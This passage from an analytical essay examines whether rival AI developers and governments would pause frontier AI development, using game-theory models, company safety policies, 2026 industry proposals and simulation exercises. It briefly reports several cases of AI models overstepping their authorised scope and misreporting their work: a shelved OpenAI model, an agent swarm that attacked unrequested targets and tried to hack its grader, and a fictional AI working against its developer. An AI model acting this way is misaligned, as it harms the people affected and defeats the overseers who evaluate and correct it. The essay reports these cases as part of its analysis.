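Combining the two conditions for both countries gives four situations. In what the paper calls Preemption, a race is the only stable outcome. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In Trust, both racing and both pausing are stable, as in a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both pause without needing to trust each other. The table shows the values of C that lead to each.

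| Lead (Δ) | Both race | Only the frontrunner pauses | Trust needed | Both pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | Never | Below 3.9 | Never | Above 3.9 |

Near-parity is the most dangerous position, because a race can then persist at the highest values of C. If the countries are level and both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82% and the other's falls to 18%. A frontrunner with a lead of 0.3 risks much less by being careful. It wins 95% of the time if both are careful, and 82% of the time if only the laggard races.

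Exact parity does, however, make a pause easier to agree on. Level countries can agree to pause once C is above 1.6, while a country that is 0.2 behind won't agree until C is 3.6, because it has little hope without a risky sprint. The range of C in which a race is the only stable outcome is widest when the lead is about 0.13, slightly less than the speed that racing adds. At that lead, the range extends up to 3.1.

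Two of these results look inconsistent with the simpler model. At a p of 15%, W/(W + D) implies that D must be at least 5.7 times W, while Roussel and colleagues' model requires only 1.6 times at parity, because pausing countries keep an even chance of a safe victory and so give up less by pausing. A high enough C can also make the careful country pause when its rival won't, because it still has an 18% chance of winning against a racer, and if it wins there is no catastrophe. If that chance fell to zero, C would cancel out again, as D does in Tan's model.

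Both thresholds also depend on the winner's advantage, u, and the uncertainty, σ. If u falls from 1 to 0.7, level countries can agree to pause once C reaches 0.8, and a race stops being stable once C reaches 5.9. If σ doubles to 0.2 instead, those thresholds are 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed is worth less to a country that doesn't know how far away the finish is.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also compare careful with hurried development, and assume that one of two countries will certainly succeed. If both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. A careful country facing a hurried one has a chance x, which is less than half. If either hurries, both bear a cost c, which plays the role of pD. Let G be the difference between what the first and second countries get. The game is then a prisoner's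 dilemma if

(0.5 − x)G > c

and otherwise a stag hunt. The left side is what a country gains by hurrying while its rival is careful. If G is 10 and x is 0.2, for example, hurrying is worth 3, so the two countries can cooperate only if c is more than 3. If the rival is already hurrying, both will pay c in any case, so it drops out and hurrying is always better.

Abraham and colleagues also let the race run for many rounds, each with some chance that superintelligence arrives, while both countries earn money from ordinary AI. Suppose each country earns 1 per round if both are careful, 0.5 if both hurry, and 1.5 if it hurries alone. With G and x as before and a c of 1, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. But if each country threatens to hurry permanently once the other does, both stay careful as long as the chance of superintelligence arriving in any one round is below about 39%.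 The threat weakens as superintelligence gets closer, because fewer rounds are left in which to carry it out. So an agreement is easier to keep while superintelligence still seems some way off.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper, Root (2026) adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

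### What an agreement must supply

Verification reassures nervous governments and also makes cheating less attractive, because a country that gets caught ends up in a race. Suppose inspectors have a probability v of catching a cheat early enough for the other side to rejoin the race on equal terms. In the first table, where p is 5%, cheating is worth 5 if it goes unnoticed and −4.5 if it starts a race, so cheating is worse than complying once v is above 53%. If p is 1%, v has to be above 91%. Good monitoring can therefore keep both sides in an agreement even when p is below W/(W + D), where the game would be a prisoner's dilemma without monitoring.

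Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that states seldom sign arms control treaties because monitoring good enough to prove compliance can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is smaller for superintelligence than for most weapons. A project to build it would need enormous data centres that satellites can already see, and governments could keep their military AI on other sites. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips would provide further checks.

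They admit this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use far less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. As algorithms improved, a moratorium that depended on counting chips would get steadily harder to verify, so it would have to produce a safer way of building AI, or some other check, before people could build superintelligence on such hardware.

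Inspectors must also find cheating in time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that agree to develop AI no faster than safety research advances. Each firm sees only the models its rival has released, which are older than the ones the rival uses internally. A firm that cheats can therefore build a lead before anyone notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then starts to race.

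No agreement of this kind survives if running ahead of safety research is only slightly dangerous, but an agreement can survive any delay in detection if the danger is great enough. Between these extremes, an agreement can survive delays only up to a maximum, which grows quickly with the danger. With one set of values from the paper and a constant level of danger, raising that level by 29% triples the maximum delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing independent evaluators inside companies so that rivals learn about internal models before release.

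Faster detection doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin*, by the same two economists, allows for the possibility that a rival is irrational and will never stop. Firms that trust each other very little race until disaster strikes, while two rational firms with high trust almost always stop. At intermediate levels of trust, either can happen. Better monitoring may then at first make an early stop less likely, because each firm can quickly see whether its rival has stopped and is tempted to let the rival stop first. The problem disappears once detection is fast enough, but a treaty could avoid it more simply by setting a date on which both sides stop.

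A laggard may need something in return for quitting. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) model a frontrunner that shares its discoveries so that the laggard gives up the race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

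In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a laggard that is 0.2 behind keeps racing until C reaches 3.6 if the loser gets nothing, but quits at a C of 1.3 if sharing halves the winner's advantage. But the frontrunner would have to be careful about what it shared. Medicines made with AI would give the laggard a reason to quit, while details of how to train the AI could help it catch up and tempt it to cheat. Safety research is probably the best thing to share, since it lowers p even if the laggard breaks its promise.

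None of this is enough if leaders don't believe in the danger. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaders who expected themselves and their children to die would sign a treaty, keep to it and help to enforce it. As evidence, they point out that North Korea broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has never used them, because it knows that nobody would win a nuclear war.

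The example of North Korea supports only half of the argument. It suggests that even a reckless government avoids suicide. But North Korea did build nuclear weapons, in defiance of a treaty, because it thought that having them was safe. Building superintelligence is itself the dangerous step, and a government that thought it could control the AI might break an AI treaty for the same reason.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some governments may not be convinced, and they want the others to threaten those governments with force, which brings all the difficulties of such threats. Katzke and Futerman think that a treaty would need little enforcement, because no rational state that trusted the others even a little would want to build a superintelligence. They are probably right about governments that share a high estimate of p, but governments that don't are harder cases.

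### Leaders who would still race

An agreement depends on the less worried side. Suppose A's leader puts p at 30%, B's leader puts it at 3%, and D is 9W for both. B's leader sees a prisoner's dilemma and races. If A's leader knows this, q is close to 1, and A races too despite its higher estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares call a leader who sees a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone reckless. But by the W/(W + D) rule, building at those odds is in the leader's self-interest unless D is more than 19 times W.

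In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a low estimate of the risk from racing also greatly raises the C needed for a mutual pause. If the countries are level and a leader expects the same gain in speed from racing but thinks the risk is 5% instead of 15%, the C needed rises from 1.6 to 6.8. At a 1% risk, it is 38.

Roussel and colleagues believe governments are becoming more worried. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries set up in 2023 and 2024. This is weak evidence about the few people who would decide. Britain and the United States have since dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. A leader can also recognize the danger and still race. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were to fall behind, much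 as some people said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War.

Personal interests can raise the threshold further. A safe superintelligence might cure most diseases and slow ageing. A leader might expect to live another 20 years, care only about staying alive, and think that a safe AI would add 180 years. W would then be nine times D, so the threshold would be 90%.

That calculation assumes that the leader must choose between this AI and none. If a moratorium would lead to a safe AI in ten years, the leader loses by waiting only if they die first. A leader with a 30% chance of dying within ten years should prefer to wait if p is above roughly 30%. This threshold rises with the leader's age, and Trump is 80 and Xi is 73. In September 2025 a live microphone in Beijing picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. Nobody knows whether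 hopes of living longer affect either government's AI policy. Leaders who care about their grandchildren have much more reason to wait, because the young would probably live to see a safe AI and would lose the most in a catastrophe.

More racers make trust harder to maintain. If each rival has an independent 5% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 5% with one rival, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. A country with a p of 20% and a D of 9W could tolerate a chance of roughly 56%, so it would keep to an agreement with ten rivals but probably not with twenty. Few states could build a superintelligence today, which is a reason to negotiate before the number grows. Within one country, a government can make rules for every company at once. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that mergers between AI companies could sometimes leave society better off, because a crowded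 industry races harder.

In *Racing to Ruin*, extra firms are less of a problem as long as everyone can immediately see when a firm stops. The last firm still racing would prefer to stop, because no rival is still racing. The second-last firm knows this, so it can safely stop first, and the same logic extends back through any number of firms. This reasoning fails if even one firm can hide what it is doing or doesn't believe in the danger.

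All these calculations assume that only the first superintelligence matters. Roussel and colleagues mention that the loser might later finish its own AI, which would be a separate danger, as in Gan's model. If each AI has the same independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, A does better to stop if p is greater than W/D, even if A is certain that B will go ahead. If D is 9W, this threshold is 11%, barely above the 10% at which mutual stopping becomes stable, so the two countries would hardly need to trust each other.

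## Whether AI developers stop when a rival is close

In late 2026 almost every leading AI developer has a rival close behind it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November that the American companies building the most capable models are "rarely more than a few months apart" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He also wrote that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China (reported in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Amodei runs one of these companies, and a narrow gap makes any delay by his company look like a bigger sacrifice, but November's test scores also showed OpenAI and Anthropic almost level.

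The United States has a much larger lead in computing power. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimated in October that the US had about nine times as much computing power for AI as China.

Models of an AI race suggest that self-interested developers this close together will keep going unless each expects the others to stop. The companies' written promises and their actions in 2026 partly test this prediction.

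### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It planned to settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

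If two companies both sincerely promised to help whichever one was ahead, they would have little reason to race or cut corners. But OpenAI's promise covered only safety-conscious rivals, which left out the harder case of careless ones. OpenAI would also decide for itself which rivals qualified, and few companies think their closest competitor is more careful than they are.

Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's newer statement of principles doesn't mention stepping aside. The statement calls OpenAI "a much larger force in the world" than it used to be. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". He proposes sharing the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. That might stop one company or country from gaining too much power, but it does little about an AI that nobody controls. The charter was still on OpenAI's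 website in June 2026, so the company may never have formally withdrawn the promise to step aside, but its competitors can hardly count on it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a broader promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy listed levels of capability and the safeguards each one required, and that Anthropic would pause if it reached a level without those safeguards.

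The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic added a less extreme exception. If another developer was about to pass a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because doing so would add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to regulate.

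On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and dropped the general promise to pause. In the current version, dated 8 July, it blames "a collective action problem", since the total risk depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member objected to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

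This is close to Tan's assumption that the rival will deploy whatever the other side does, but it isn't obviously right for a single company. In Gan's model, one laboratory that almost stops lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, even though the other two carry on. If that figure is right, a pause by Anthropic would make the world less safe only if losing its research and influence raised the danger from the other laboratories by more than 18 points. That is possible, but the policy contains no estimate of this effect.

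Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that has helped to double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
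| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor is close, and its safety is weak or unknown | No promise to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |

The promises therefore apply if Anthropic is well ahead or if everyone in the race is careful. With rivals a few months behind, the third row is the most likely to apply. It may apply already, since Constantin reports that Anthropic said this autumn it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

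Uncertainty about rivals also favours carrying on. Both promises apply only if there is clear or strong evidence about competitors, who keep their best models secret, and Anthropic judges that evidence itself. A stricter policy would require Anthropic to stop unless it had strong evidence that its rivals were going ahead. However, if the company relies heavily on its rivals' behaviour to justify a risk, it must publish an analysis of the competition and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must approve the decision.

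In a later revision, in April, Anthropic added that it might pause even when neither promise applied. In July it narrowed the definition of a highly capable model. The threshold isn't met if AI research tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is steady or slowing. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and says such a trend could well continue without accelerating.

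Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer believe any laboratory's safety promises. Conditional promises can be useful in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to stop if the other does, because "I will stop if you do" is the assurance both need. But Anthropic did damage by replacing an almost unconditional promise when keeping it was about to require sacrifice, because rivals will expect it to replace the new one too. Anthropic could reply that leaving in place a promise it wasn't going to keep would have misled people more.

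### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made their policies depend on what competitors do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the danger. The framework is stricter about models at its highest level of risk, whose development should halt until OpenAI has worked out adequate safeguards.

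Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that it might follow its own protocols only if others adopted similar ones. It reasoned that one company's precautions are much less valuable if the rest of the field doesn't take them. The May 2024 version had mentioned pausing deployment or further development if a model became dangerous before the company had suitable safeguards.

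All three companies have therefore told their competitors, in effect, that they may weaken their precautions if a rival is careless. They are being honest about the incentives, but a company that wants to keep going can nearly always find a rival whose safety it has reason to doubt.

### Delayed releases and delayed training

The companies have sometimes been more careful than their policies require. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model had been due to power ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether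 it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

OpenAI chose not to release a finished model while Anthropic was level with it or ahead, which is some evidence against the view that a company in a close race will release anything. But a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, and OpenAI's customers would have noticed. OpenAI itself would have borne much of that harm, whereas others would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. OpenAI also lost little by holding the model back, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and remained one of the leading developers.

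OpenAI did not stop developing AI either. A company that delays a release loses sales, but it can keep using the model internally and training the next one. The difference between delaying a release and stopping development matters a great deal for the danger of losing control, because an AI could escape from its developer's computers without ever going on sale. Anthropic's measures of November 2026, which Constantin and Parekh describe, go further.

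| Decision | What it holds back | How long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | For good, though a successor followed in November |
| Anthropic pauses general releases of new frontier models | Release | Until it is better at detecting misuse |
| Anthropic waits before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable | One use in research | 14 days |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining of its next models | Development | At least six weeks, from November to January |

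Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic says it will use the extra time to protect the next model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. It says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. No incident caused the delay. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others.

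Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between a ninth and a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months over China. Anthropic accepted that loss without assurance that others would do the same. The day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. The strict claim that nobody slows down alone is therefore false.

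The delay does not show much more than that. Anthropic's research continues during it, and Parekh notes that Amodei calls the measures experiments, not permanent commitments. A company may accept a six-week delay because six weeks won't decide the race. Investors do not seem to have minded. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares, which had fallen below their initial price of $83 a week earlier, rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but one would expect the share price to fall if any delay were commercially ruinous.

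### Proposals to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter asking for a way to slow down together. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 28 July that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now lists 1,171 names, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a joint slowdown would need, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The statement does not name China, but an international effort to pace the whole frontier would eventually have to include it.

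Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his alarm at an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

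He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, and he proposed three steps.

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of this would need government support because it is legally difficult. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
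3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the first step is unilateral. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for an American law. Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally. The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block training as well as release, and evaluators would work inside the companies. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days by Parekh's account, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The law would also block models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

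A legally required wait is easier for each company to accept than a voluntary one, because its American rivals have to wait too. That may explain why Anthropic's voluntary wait is only 14 days. The requirement would not bind Chinese companies, so each wait could use up part of the American lead. A wait of 60 to 90 days is a third to a half of a six-month lead, though the loss would be smaller than that because researchers could keep using older models.

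Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wants cooperation with China on safety but also tighter controls on chip exports. In an essay about 2028, Anthropic urges America and its allies not "to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up".

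These two aims conflict to some extent. A bigger lead lets the American companies slow down without being overtaken, so export controls help if China won't cooperate. But Roussel and colleagues found that a country that is well behind is harder to persuade to pause. China may also doubt that a country trying to keep it behind is offering a fair agreement.

Parrack thinks the United States can risk slowing down because its main advantage is computing power, not a few months of research. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments, so one with nine times as much could recover lost time quickly. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States could not. If five American companies shared the American total equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese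 project. The argument also depends on export controls continuing to work.

OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November, when Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) discusses the proposal alongside Amodei's.

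They suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Kaplan replied on 4 December, in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. He still published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI. A shared measure could help bring in China, because many Chinese companies publish their models' weights and anyone can test those models, but outsiders could not test a model that a company kept to itself.

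### Who should set the pace

Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, writes that Amodei's competitors Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had all publicly agreed with the September essay by the night it came out. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had argued against slowing down two days earlier. Nvidia sells chips to most of the competing AI developers, so it profits from the race whoever wins.

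The quick agreement is consistent with a stag hunt, but agreeing required no sacrifice. A company that intended to keep racing would also have had good reason to agree, since doing so would make it look responsible and might persuade a rival to slow down.

Others think the companies should not be setting the terms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doesn't want the industry to police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition, had made a profit in two quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. After the November essay, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term refers to rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, often by keeping out competitors. Terry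 (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also found a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

Amodei had anticipated the charge in September, writing that Anthropic had long argued for regulation even when this brought accusations of hype or regulatory capture. His proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which partly answers the objection because it spares small firms. A waiting period would also most burden the company with the strongest model, which in November was arguably Anthropic. But a rich company can pay for testing and evaluators more easily than one trying to catch up, and any limit on progress tends to keep the current leaders ahead. Since a rule can protect both the public and the market share of the company proposing it, Congress would do better to judge the rules on their merits than to judge the company's motives.

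The opposite complaint is that the companies are doing far too little. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, four days before Amodei's first essay. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quotes him accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in public. If so, the companies already believe in the danger, and a lack of trust, more than a lack of concern, keeps them from doing more.

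### What the two governments have said

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has promised to stop if the other does. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times in May 2025 that he was unsure whether the United States could pause even if AI became dangerous, because China might not. His uncertainty was about q, the probability that the rival goes ahead anyway.

The administration has since sounded less interested in a slowdown. Parekh writes that neither Washington nor Beijing took up Amodei's September call, and that Washington then dismissed it as a hoax. In posts that week, Trump again stressed the importance of winning. Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers around the world had mixed reactions and had not settled how to balance safety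 against innovation.

American officials have nevertheless interfered with AI companies. In June 2026, according to Parekh, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages companies to admit outside evaluators. The government can delay a release, but it has not used that power to halt AI development, and a president who believes the race decides everything would be unlikely to do so.

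In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to halt AI at critical moments, and in November 2026 Xi called for AI to remain under human control. But a country that insists on being able to switch off an AI system may still build it, and neither man offered to give up a Chinese project.

Company chiefs have therefore gone further than either government, and no head of state has publicly gone as far as Hassabis and Amodei did at Davos.

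### Simulated races

Role-playing exercises are another source of evidence, because players can face a close rival many times. The largest published set comes from Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies, choosing policies and research priorities as their AI grows more powerful each round. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games that they and other facilitators ran over four years.

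In the games, races were destabilising, and good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams with strong incentives to compete. Players often reached international agreements, but these were hard to keep. Cyberattacks mattered a great deal because a team that had fallen behind could steal what it had not developed. An unexpected crisis could also change the course of a game.

The study is based on the facilitators' experience and doesn't report how often players stopped. Most of the games took place before AI was doing much AI research. Players who choose to attend an exercise on AI risk may be more cautious than real executives, or more reckless because nobody will die. They often raced anyway, which suggests that awareness of the danger isn't enough to stop a race, as the models predict when trust is low.

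Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues used about 25 tabletop exercises to prepare *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional account of the next few years. In the story, an American company finds evidence that its best AI is working against it, while a Chinese project is about two months behind. The company races on in one ending and slows down in the other. Kokotajlo's team wrote the racing ending first and added the other to show a more hopeful outcome. This shows what a well-informed group found plausible, but it is not a result of the exercises.

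RAND has also run exercises about AI emergencies. In one, described in *Infinite Potential: Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025), players acting as senior American officials respond to cyberattacks by AI agents that may be out of anyone's control. They have to work out who or what is responsible before they can decide what to do. The exercise tests how a government handles a disaster that has already begun, so it doesn't show whether a government would stop its own project beforehand.

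None of these exercises measures how the distance between rivals affects the decision to stop, though this would be fairly easy to test. Different groups could play the same scenario with the rival two weeks, three months or a year behind, and the organisers could record how many groups stopped and why. They could also let some groups inspect the rival's project, to see whether verification changed more minds than frightening evidence about the AI.

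### Company chiefs and heads of state

Stopping should be easier for a company than for a country. A company chief who stops puts the company's position at risk, while a head of state may fear for the nation's independence. If OpenAI loses to Anthropic, OpenAI's staff and shareholders still live under American law. In the earlier example with a p of 20% and a D of 9W, a country that thinks losing would be five times as bad as winning is good does better to stop only if the chance that its rival goes ahead is at most 29%. For a company that would gain nothing and lose nothing if its rival won, the limit is 71%.

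But companies have more rivals. If a company has four rivals that decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is below 71% only if each has less than about a 27% chance of doing so. A company can also lose more than the prize, because if it has borrowed and spent heavily in the expectation of winning, it may not survive a long halt.

Much also depends on whose losses the chief counts. A catastrophe could kill the chief, the shareholders and everyone they know. But a chief who counted only the company's financial losses would have a D no larger than the value of the company, and would probably race even at quite a high p. OpenAI's restructuring terms are meant to prevent this. Not For Private Gain (2026) explains that when OpenAI's commercial arm makes decisions about safety and security, it must consider only its mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The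 nonprofit that oversees the commercial arm can remove its directors and require it to reduce risks.

Such rules can keep shareholders' profits out of the decision, but they can't determine what the board decides. A board devoted to humanity's benefit may still race because of the saviour premium, if it thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pause and Vance's doubts about pausing rest on the same belief, that someone else would build the AI anyway. This belief is more convincing when a company holds it than when a country does, because several other companies could replace it within months. If the United States stopped all its companies at once, only China would be close enough to take the lead soon.

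Employees can restrain a company, whereas citizens rarely restrain a government's secret projects. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became more interested in the practice when candidates who turned them down gave it as their reason. Researchers who leave can take scarce skills to a competitor, so a chief executive has a commercial reason to listen to them. The same pressure could make a long halt harder to sustain if ambitious researchers left for a company that was still building.

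A CEO can also ask the government to make every domestic competitor stop at the same time, as Amodei has begun to do. A head of state has no higher authority to ask and would have to reach an agreement with the rival.
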